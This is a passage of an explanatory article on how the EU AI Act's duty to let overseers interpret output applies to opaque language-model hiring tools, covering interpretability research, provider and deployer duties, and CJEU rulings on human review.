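# Human oversight of AI systems whose output people cannot interpret

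## Overseers, outputs and opaque models

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches what an AI system produces and has the power to correct or stop it. Lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard where a system's mistakes can deprive someone of a job or a loan. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. High-risk systems are those in uses, such as hiring, that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. Many newer systems run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of learned numbers that take in text and produce text. Nobody can fully follow how such a model gets from its input to its output, so it is unclear what the duty to interpret output requires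 of overseers and whether their oversight can be more than a formality.

A recruiter opens a job application. A screening system built on a large language model has given the applicant 62 out of 100 and the label "not recommended". Below the label is a paragraph of reasons: the applicant has solid experience but has changed jobs often and has never led a team. The recruiter must decide whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

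### What the score stands for, why it came out, whether it is right

The recruiter can ask what the 62 stands for, why this applicant got it, and whether it is right. Each question requires different evidence, though people easily confuse them in conversation.

An applicant's score of 62 might be the share of the advertised requirements that the applicant meets. It might be a rank, with 62 percent of earlier applicants below it. Or it might estimate the chance that the company's recruiters, going by their past choices, would invite this person, in which case it reflects the recruiters as much as the applicant. Someone who mistakes one of these meanings for another will misuse a correct score. *Interpreting* an output means finding out what it stands for and how far one can rely on it. A recruiter could learn all of this from documentation and testing without knowing why this applicant got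 62 and not 75.

*Explaining* a score means saying why the system gave it. Suppose the true explanation is that a two-year gap in the CV lowered the score. This is useful to know, and the recruiter may find the reason unacceptable if the gap was parental leave. But it doesn't settle whether the applicant would do the job well, because a score can be right or wrong whether or not the reason for it seems good.

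*Verifying* means finding out whether the output is right without having to understand the model. The recruiter can ring a former employer or set a work test. If the applicant does brilliantly on the test, the recruiter has grounds to doubt "not recommended" without knowing how the system arrived at it. Hiring decisions are hard to verify, however, because a rejected applicant never does the job, so the company rarely learns that a rejection was a mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people often have no natural baseline for judging a system's credit scores or evaluations of job performance. Some parts of an output are much easier to verify. If the paragraph of reasons includes the claim that the applicant has no driving licence, the recruiter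 can check it against the application in seconds.

Official documents define interpretability and explainability inconsistently. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), interpretability concerns what a system's output means in the context of its purpose, and explainability concerns the system's underlying mechanisms. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) instead defines interpretability as the degree to which people can grasp how a model makes decisions, and explainability as giving a clear account of a particular decision, if necessary with a separate tool applied afterwards. A neural network can therefore be explainable without being interpretable under the EDPS's definitions, which would be an odd thing to say under NIST's.

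The AI Act refers to interpreting an output, which is closer to NIST's use of the term. But NIST also lets interpretability cover "why" a system made a decision, so the term has a narrow sense and a stronger one. In the narrow sense, the recruiter interprets the score of 62 by knowing what it stands for and how far to trust it. In the stronger sense, the recruiter must also know why this applicant got it. Good documentation and testing can provide most of what the narrow sense requires, but the stronger sense requires someone who can explain the model. Neither sense includes verifying the output. NIST treats accuracy as a separate property and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

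### Who does what

The company that sells the screening system is its *provider*. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The recruiter's employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds a screening tool for its own hiring is both. The recruiter is the *overseer*, the person whom the deployer assigns to watch the system's results and accept, correct or stop them. The Act uses the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" rather than a single word for this role.

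Providers often build on another company's model. A seller of hiring software, for example, can use a general-purpose model from a different firm, which makes the seller a "downstream provider" under the Act. The recruiter is then two companies away from the people who trained the model. The seller may not be much better placed to study the model, since it may only be able to send it text and get text back. Studying what happens inside a model requires access to its internal activity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this access is often missing once a model is in use.

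The EU AI Act and the EDPS's work on oversight use the word "operator" differently. In the Act, it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an overarching category that allows common rules for all of them. The recruiter's employer is therefore an operator, but the recruiter is not. The EDPS uses the word for the person who is trained to supervise the system and has the authority to override it. Readers who miss the difference may attribute a company's legal duties to one of its employees.

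An *override* is a decision by the overseer that replaces the system's, as when the recruiter invites an applicant despite the "not recommended" label. Stopping the system is a bigger step, because it halts the scoring of every application. The powers an overseer needs depend on the setting. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) compare a factory robot, which might need a stop button, with an AI tool that assesses university applications. For the AI tool, it may be enough that the person can overwrite or disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If a manager returns every "not recommended" applicant to the rejection pile, the recruiter has no override, even if the software offers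 one. A working override doesn't guarantee a correct decision either, since the recruiter may be wrong.

### Why even the makers cannot read the model

An old-fashioned scorecard shows what the recruiter is missing. Suppose the employer scored applications with this rule and invited everyone with at least 70 points:

score = 8 × years of relevant experience (counting at most 5) + 30 for the required licence + 15 for a second language + 15 for having led a team

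An applicant with four years of experience and the licence, but neither of the other two, gets 32 + 30 = 62. The recruiter can see why, and that one more year would have brought the applicant to 70 and an interview. The EDPS's example of a highly interpretable model is a similar formula, which estimates a property's price by adding fixed amounts for floor area, rooms and postcode to a base of 100,000. Such a rule can still be a bad one. Nothing in the scorecard shows that a fifth year of experience makes a better employee, or that 70 is a sensible cut-off, but people can see these assumptions and object to them.

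The developers of a large language model choose its design and training procedure, but they don't write rules like this into it. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

In a simple version of the screening system, the software passes the model the job advertisement, the application and an instruction to produce a score with reasons. The model converts this text into long lists of numbers and runs them through many layers of arithmetic with its learned numbers. This produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The score, 62, is one of the pieces picked this way.

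So the 62 is a piece of text and need not be the sum of anything. This makes even the narrow kind of interpreting harder than it was with the scorecard, where the points define the score. The provider has to compare many scores with some later result, such as how applicants did at interview, before anyone can tell what a 62 indicates. Systems also often pick the next piece of text partly at random, so the same application might get a 58 tomorrow.

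Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. Someone with a full copy of the model can inspect every step of the arithmetic and still not know why it gave an applicant a score of 62. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) states, "Every component is explainable; the assembled behavior is not." If an employer publishes a confidential scorecard, anyone can read the rule, but publishing a language model releases billions of numbers that no one can read in that way.

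Examining individual neurons, the small units whose activity each layer computes, does not reliably show which part of the model represents "has changed jobs often" or how much it affected the score. A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to *superposition*, in which a model stores more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, partly by letting features that rarely occur together overlap. An input may involve only a few features and still activate many more neurons, which makes it effectively impossible to match particular neurons with particular features.

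The interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, and that most of them fire in one kind of context for one nameable reason, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026). If Goodfire is right, the search for parts gets easier. The recruiter would still be far from an answer, because labelling individual neurons does not explain how a great many of them together produced a 62. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can find one real pathway through a model and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the pathway it found would have been enough to produce that behaviour.

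Interpretability teams at two AI developers have adopted more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude models, and it now gives more weight to work that can help safety within about 18 months. Both teams still study the internals of models.

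The recruiter also has the paragraph of reasons, but the model generated it in the same way as the 62, one piece of text after another, so it is more output. If the score comes first, the paragraph cannot have influenced it. Some systems have the model write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. That text feeds into the calculation of the score and may shape it, but it need not include everything that mattered, and stated reasons can differ from what actually produced an answer. Lindsey reports a growing concern that models now do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out.

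The recruiter can still make some use of the paragraph. The CV may show that "has never led a team" is false, though it will not show whether that claim affected the 62.

### Meaningful oversight and automation bias

A recruiter who can neither explain a score nor easily verify it can still click "confirm". Whether that counts as oversight depends on the definition. The EDPS describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It focuses on real-time oversight, when the person can still act before the output takes effect, in this case before a rejection goes out.

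The EDPS defines oversight as *meaningful* when a person takes an active part and the system's decisions get better as a result, so going through the motions doesn't count. The person must have the power and the position to monitor the system substantively. Oversight is *effective* when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable.

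"Meaningful" and "effective" oversight are hard to separate, since the definitions of both mention better decisions. Roughly, "meaningful" describes the person's role and "effective" describes the result. On a strict reading of the EDPS's wording, though, oversight by a conscientious recruiter with time, information and authority would not be meaningful if the recruiter's invitations turned out no better than the system's own. A more workable test is to call oversight meaningful if the recruiter's involvement can improve the decisions, and effective if it did. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms and ask whether the overseer has the power to make a difference, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions and has intentions that fit the role. None of these definitions is law, and the EDPS states that it is not offering a legal interpretation.

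Oversight can become a formality without anyone intending it. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By the fortieth application of the afternoon, the recruiter may read "not recommended" first and then glance at the CV to confirm it. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect an automated one.

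Frequent agreement with the system does not by itself prove automation bias. If the system is right about most applicants, a careful recruiter will also agree with it most of the time, so the rate of agreement alone may not distinguish a careful recruiter from a careless one. The two differ in how they handle the applications that the system gets wrong.

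## What the EU AI Act requires of people who interpret outputs

Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act, which covers interpreting outputs, puts no duty on the recruiter. The provider has to supply the screening system in a form that lets overseers interpret its output, and the employer has to choose suitable people to oversee it. If the recruiter cannot interpret the 62 because they lacked information, the provider may be in breach. If they lacked training, the employer may be.

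Neither of them has to comply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI embedded in products that EU product law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus did not amend Article 14. The Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and Article 14 has none.

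### The wording of Article 14(4)(c)

Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, keep automation bias in mind, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. The requirement on interpreting output is a single line, but the meaning of almost every phrase in it is open to dispute.

The Act requires that overseers be "enabled" to interpret a system's output, so compliance depends on what the recruiter could do with the system as delivered. A provider is not in breach when a recruiter ignores a clear manual, but it is in breach when it supplies no manual, even if a skilled recruiter manages without one.

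The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities, so a provider can do less where less is at stake or where an ability makes little sense. For example, a stop button adds little to software that scores one batch of applications overnight and then shuts down. A provider would have a harder time using these words to justify dropping interpretation entirely from a hiring system, because the five abilities are meant to implement Article 14(1), which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

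"Correctly" implies that an overseer can misinterpret an output, for example by mistaking a rank for the share of requirements met. An explanation feature can also mislead the overseer. If the provider adds a panel that attributes the low score to frequent job changes, when the gap in the CV lowered it, a recruiter who relies on the panel will misinterpret the score. A provider therefore can't meet a duty to enable correct interpretation with explanations that are plausible but inaccurate.

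Overseers must interpret the system's "output". A separate point in the same paragraph of the Act covers understanding the system, but it refers only to the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and does not mention its inner workings. In the recruiter's case, the output includes the paragraph of reasons, so interpreting it correctly includes knowing that the stated reasons may not be what produced the score.

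The provision ends with "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This could mean that overseers interpret the output with the help of whatever tools exist, or that nobody can expect them to interpret more than existing tools permit. "For example" fits the first reading better, because it would be strange to state one limit as an example and leave the others unnamed.

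The Act doesn't define "available", so it is also unclear to whom the tools must be available. A method that needs access to a model's internal activity may be available to the company that trained the model but not to a seller who builds on it.

### The provisions around it

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It has no exception for systems that are hard to understand. Under Article 14(3), providers must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of a hiring system that can't build an explanation feature must therefore identify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as giving a work test to every applicant whom the system rejects by a narrow margin.

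Article 13(1) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 13(3)(b) lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's expected accuracy, the circumstances that may lower it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Only "where applicable" must the instructions also cover the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to *explaining* its output, and information that enables deployers to *interpret* the output. The drafters evidently saw explaining and interpreting as different things, and they seem to have expected that some high-risk systems would have no means of explaining their output.

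Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, including the technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret, and doesn't qualify this with "where applicable". Annex IV, which sets out the technical file that a provider prepares for the authorities, also requires an assessment of which technical measures are needed for this purpose. The provider of an opaque screening system therefore has to write either that recruiters need no technical help interpreting the score or that they need help the system doesn't provide.

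Article 26(2) requires deployers, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For the recruiter, this means at least learning what the 62 stands for and being free to invite the applicant anyway. Training can't convey information that the provider never supplied, so complying with Article 26(2) can't make up for a failure under Articles 13 and 14.

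Article 8(1) qualifies all the requirements on providers. Systems must comply "taking into account" their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI. This helps a provider when nobody in the field can do what an overseer would like. But the provider doesn't control what counts as the state of the art, so one that hasn't kept up with well-known methods can't claim that none are available.

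### How the text changed after 2021

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, while the final Act requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. Taken literally, the original standard would have been impossible to meet for a large language model, since even its developers can't list everything it can and can't do.

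Under the 2021 version of the point on interpretation, overseers were to take into account "in particular the characteristics of the system" and the available tools. A provider could have argued that opacity is a characteristic of neural networks, so their overseers need to interpret less. The final text drops that phrase, which weakens the argument, but a provider could still make it because the words "for example" leave the list of considerations open. The final text also adds the two items about explaining and interpreting outputs to the instructions for use.

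In June 2023 the European Parliament tried to make Article 13 more specific with an amendment that defined transparency as using all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. The negotiators dropped the definition. They may have found it redundant, because Article 8(1) already refers to the state of the art, so it would be risky to infer much from its removal.

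### When no tool can explain the score

Suppose that no available method can show why this applicant got a 62. There are at least three ways to read the provider's duty.

On a *sliding* reading, the provider owes little where the state of the art offers little, and the duty grows as the tools improve. Article 8(1) supports this reading, as do the words "available" and "proportionate", and Parliament's failed amendment would have come close to writing it into law. But if choosing a more opaque technology shrinks the duty, providers have an incentive to choose systems that nobody can interpret. The seller, for example, chose to build on a large language model and could have used a scorecard. Counting simpler models among the "available" methods could repair the reading, but the seller would then have to show that the language model is good enough at screening to justify its opacity, and nothing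 in Article 14 sets up such a comparison. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that the Act treats transparency as a means to wider ends such as accountability and human rights. If so, it would be odd for the duty to fall away just because the usual means are missing.

On a *strict* reading, the provider must ensure that overseers can interpret the output. If they can't, the system fails Article 14 and the provider may not sell it for that use. The best support in the text is Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight and makes no exception for difficult technology. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that some people expect the Act to force transparent models to replace opaque ones. Providers might hope to satisfy the strict reading by adding a tool that generates explanations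 afterwards. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that such tools can't serve the law's aims when those giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests, because many different explanations fit the same output and the giver can pick a convenient one.

The strict reading would ban too much. If "interpret" includes knowing why the applicant got a 62, nobody could lawfully sell a screening system built on a large language model. The Act bans certain practices outright, nine by the count on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but using an opaque model isn't one of them. On the same page, the Commission writes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, cites hiring as a case where this matters, and gives this as a reason for the rules. If lawmakers knew about this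 problem and wanted to keep such systems out of hiring, they would probably have said so in the Act.

On the *narrow* reading, instructions and training can be enough for people to interpret an output, without anyone explaining the model. This fits Article 13(3)(b), which mentions explaining and interpreting separately. It is also close to the position of Panigutti and colleagues, who worked at the European Commission and argue that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, neither requiring explainable AI nor banning opaque systems. Their paper doesn't bind the Commission, but they were closer to the drafting than most.

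The narrow reading makes the Act's references to "interpretation tools" and "technical measures" almost redundant, since the drafters needed neither if a page in a manual were enough. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and a manual that describes how scores behave on average gives the recruiter no reason to distrust this particular score of 62. Verifying the score could give the recruiter a reason, but verifying a score is different from interpreting it.

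Suppose the seller has run the system on 5,000 past applications and reports in the manual that 40 percent of the applicants who scored between 60 and 65 went on to do well at interview. The table shows roughly what each reading would allow in a few cases.

| The seller's situation | Sliding reading | Strict reading, with "why" included | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the scores, and no tool can explain them | May sell | May not sell | May sell |
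| Tested the scores, but left out an explanation tool that works | May not sell | May not sell | May sell |
| Never tested the scores | May not sell | May not sell | May not sell |

A seller who never tested the scores fails the requirement under every reading. The sliding reading requires testing because it is an available method, and without testing nobody can tell what a score of 62 indicates. If a seller merely asks a language model for a number out of 100 and passes it on to recruiters, the recruiters can't interpret that number even in the narrow sense.

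The case of the omitted tool counts against the narrow reading, because a seller that leaves out a working tool doesn't seem to have taken the available tools into account. The wording best fits a combined reading, under which the provider must always supply enough information to interpret the score in the narrow sense, along with any working explanation tools the state of the art offers. A provider that can't supply the minimum information may not sell the system for that use. No court has confirmed this or any other reading, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

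### What official bodies have published

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has a guide to Article 14 with a section on interpreting outputs. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA presents it as a stopgap until European standards are ready. It tells companies to "ensure the existence" of methods and tools that allow overseers to interpret the output correctly, which goes further than taking available tools into account. It recommends that companies present information from the general to the particular, adapt the language to the reader and use counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the output to change. For the rejected applicant, a counterfactual might be that the same CV without the two-year gap would have scored 71. Experiments are needed to establish how far such statements can be trusted.

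AESIA clearly means interpreting in the stronger sense. It writes that people have to understand how a system works to monitor it, and that developers must build systems whose "reasoning mechanisms and results" people can interpret. But much of what it recommends in practice would satisfy the narrow sense. In one of its two running examples, a system proposes amounts of public aid for families. AESIA recommends that the officials in charge learn how accurately the system predicts social exclusion and how consistently it treats similar families, neither of which requires anyone to explain the model. It also recommends telling the families why they got one amount and not another, however. The guide has no advice for a company that cannot ensure that a suitable method exists. Read literally, it leaves such a company unable to comply, which amounts to the strict reading, though AESIA may just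 not have considered the case.

The European standards will matter more than any national guide. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest were still in development. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how these bodies work, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

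Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list of the DIN edition includes a clause on "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", with one part on support for the people who oversee the system and another on their training material. The clause takes up about a page, less than the one on remote biometric identification. Another clause, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", covers systems that act too fast for a person to step in. No heading gives similar prominence to systems whose output overseers can't interpret, though the draft may cover them under another heading.

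The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems count as high-risk. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", which depends on the system's intended purpose. The seller of the screening system can't avoid Article 14 by pointing to the recruiter who makes the final decision, because the need for a competent overseer follows from high-risk status and can't also exempt the system from it. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* draws the same conclusion for recruitment, where a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even if a recruiter formally decides.

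An exemption covers systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improve something a person has already finished. How people use a system can help show that it fits one of these categories. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability very likely counts as profiling. Splitting the software into parts wouldn't make it exempt either. If one module reads the CVs, a second scores them and a third ranks the scores, then under the draft, authorities would assess the combination as a single system.

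These guidelines don't explain how to interpret an output. The European Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place for an official reading of Article 14. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the work planned for 2026, but they don't seem to have been published by early December. The classification guidelines apparently haven't been finalized either. The consultation on them closed in July, and in September the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still showed a draft.

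### When the seller builds on another company's model

A company that sells a screening system running on another company's model is still the provider of that system, so it is responsible for complying with Articles 13 and 14 even if it can't inspect the model's internal workings.

An employer can become the provider without meaning to. Suppose its HR department sets up a general chatbot to score CVs. According to the European Commission's draft, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives almost this example, an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. An employer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system. It would then have to give its own recruiters instructions, accuracy figures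 and technical measures for interpreting the scores.

The chatbot's seller may also be responsible. If it presents the product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows recruiters using the chatbot to sort applications.

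The maker of a general-purpose model has more limited duties. Under Article 53, it has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum this information must cover, including the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and size, the formats of its inputs and outputs, the technical means for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Neither provision requires the maker to explain an output or gives these companies a right to examine the model's internal activity. Makers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but anyone building on an open-source model can download it and study it directly.

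In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this supply chain with the compliance and software teams of an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. They note that model makers prepare a fuller file under Annex XI, covering the model's design choices and training, but have to provide it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The company that has to prove its hiring system complies gets a less detailed version, and the maker can leave trade secrets out of it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers a standard documentation form, but signing up is voluntary and the form mostly keeps the same division. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code does not close this information gap.

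Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This could include access to a model's internal activity, but that depends on bargaining, and a small seller of HR software has little leverage over a large AI company. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues note that it hasn't published any yet.

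The seller can do a good deal of interpreting, in the narrow sense, without the model's maker. The meaning of a score of 62 depends on the seller's own instructions to the model, the job advertisements and the applicants, so only the seller, or an employer with enough data, can find out what it indicates. But if the maker updates the model, a 62 may no longer mean what it meant when the seller tested it. Punzi and colleagues list such updates among the risks that a provider has to plan for, and suggest version control and tests that catch changes in the scores.

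The seller has trouble meeting the requirement in its stronger sense. The paper's main product is a checklist for Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, with 94 items and 488 guiding questions. One of the questions for Article 14(4)(c) is which information and interpretability tools the company gives overseers, such as counterfactuals and measures of each feature's importance. The paper's reason is that recruiters should understand why a candidate got a certain score, so that they can spot errors or biased reasoning and override the system if necessary. The examples of evidence depend on the model. With an open model, a company might trace how much each part of the input contributed to the result. With a closed one, it has to work from the outputs, or remove items from a CV and record how the score changes.

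A group of researchers and bank staff who reviewed the Act line by line expects recruiters to know why an AI system produced its output, which is more than a narrow reading of the Act requires. This expectation reflects the group's view of good practice as much as its interpretation of the law, and the questions on its checklist may not have good answers. The researchers haven't yet tested the checklist with companies that run such systems, and they note that even open models remain opaque.

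The postponement temporarily widens the gap. Model makers' duties under Article 53 have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, but Article 25 won't apply to hiring systems until 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Sellers who want a compliant system ready by that date need the information and access sooner. Until then, model makers have no legal duty to provide anything beyond what Article 53 requires, so sellers have to negotiate for it.

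## How courts and data protection authorities judge human review

No court has yet ruled on Article 14. But older EU laws also require people to review automated results, and judges and regulators have had to decide when a review meets that requirement. Most of their cases concern travellers and borrowers, not job applicants.

### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) came closest to the recruiter's problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the Passenger Name Record Directive. Under the directive, a special unit in each member state receives airline booking data and tries to identify previously unsuspected passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

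Software first compares the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with criteria that the unit set in advance. If this produces a hit, an official must review it individually, by non-automated means, before the unit alerts the police or another authority.

The software makes many mistakes, partly because it runs on unverified data, so the CJEU set demanding conditions for the review. Officials need clear, objective criteria to check for false positives and discriminatory results, and the unit must document the review. If the official finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the hit on. An authority that receives a hit must, where applicable, prefer the official's conclusion to the software's.

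Under the passenger rules, a hit that the official can't back up has no consequences for the traveller. In hiring, an applicant labelled "not recommended" is often rejected unless the recruiter finds a reason to invite them. A recruiter who has only the score of 62 would have to disregard it if the passenger rules applied, but in an ordinary hiring process will probably reject the applicant.

The CJEU held that the Directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It added that such technology would be liable to "render redundant the individual review of positive matches", because it might be "impossible to understand the reason why" a program produced a hit. Travellers might also lose their right to an effective remedy, since they would struggle to show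 that a result was discriminatory.

Opacity may not make the review redundant, because an official who can't explain a hit can still look into the traveller and may find that the software confused two people with the same name. Checking for discrimination is harder. If the criteria are written down, the official can see which ones the traveller met and consider whether any of them is a proxy for ethnic origin. If the hit is unexplained, the official may clear this traveller but can't tell from one case whether the system repeatedly flags the same ethnic group. The CJEU's argument is therefore stronger for discrimination than for simple mistakes.

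The ruling is also narrow, because its ban rests on one word in one directive and applies to systems that can modify themselves. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't change its criteria while it screens applications. The CJEU's remark about opacity applies well to such a model, but it was a supporting point, cautiously worded. The court did not hold that human review of an opaque system is always worthless.

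### When the score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a broader rule in Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

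In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU limited employers' ability to avoid Article 22 by placing a recruiter between the score and the rejection. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a person a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, and the court had to decide whether the score was itself an automated decision or only preparation for the bank's decision.

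The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score counts as the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would otherwise be "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and a gap in people's protection. Without this rule, the bank could point to the employee who signed the refusal, and SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number.

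The CJEU relied on the German court's description of the bank's practice, in which an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It did not study that practice itself. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, it left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this particular refusal.

This test concerns how much weight the bank's employees gave the score, not whether they understood it. But someone who has only a score can hardly avoid drawing strongly on it. A recruiter who also has the CV and the results of a work test can treat an uninterpretable score as a minor factor, and Article 22 may then not apply. Conversely, a recruiter who understands every line of a simple scorecard but always follows it may be leaving the decision to the scorecard.

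Frequent agreement with a score doesn't by itself show that nobody checked it, and the CJEU didn't have to settle whether the bank's employees had checked the scores. An employer that wants to show that its recruiters make the decisions themselves will need other evidence, such as notes on what each recruiter checked.

Rijo notes that the ruling brought the credit bureaus that produce the scores, as well as lenders, within Article 22. A vendor that scores job applicants for employers could also be covered.

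### What the applicant may learn about the score

People can't do much to contest a score if they know nothing about how it was produced. The GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given a customer this information, or at least had not sufficiently explained why it couldn't, according to a CJEU press release. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

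The CJEU (2025) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a customer can require the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). According to Rijo, a company can't refuse just by invoking trade secrets, but must put that claim before the competent authority or court. In May 2025, an Austrian court followed the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

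The words "actually applied" cause difficulty for a system built on a large language model, because an employer that sends the applicant the model's written reasons may be passing on principles that the system never applied. The employer can truthfully report which documents and instructions the model received and what the cut-off was. The CJEU has not decided whether that is enough when nobody can state the principles the model applied.

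This right belongs to the applicant and does not directly help the recruiter, but an employer that can give its recruiter only a number will have trouble answering the applicant. However, the right applies to automated decisions, so if the recruiter's review counts as meaningful, the employer can argue that the applicant has no claim to this information.

### How regulators test for meaningful intervention

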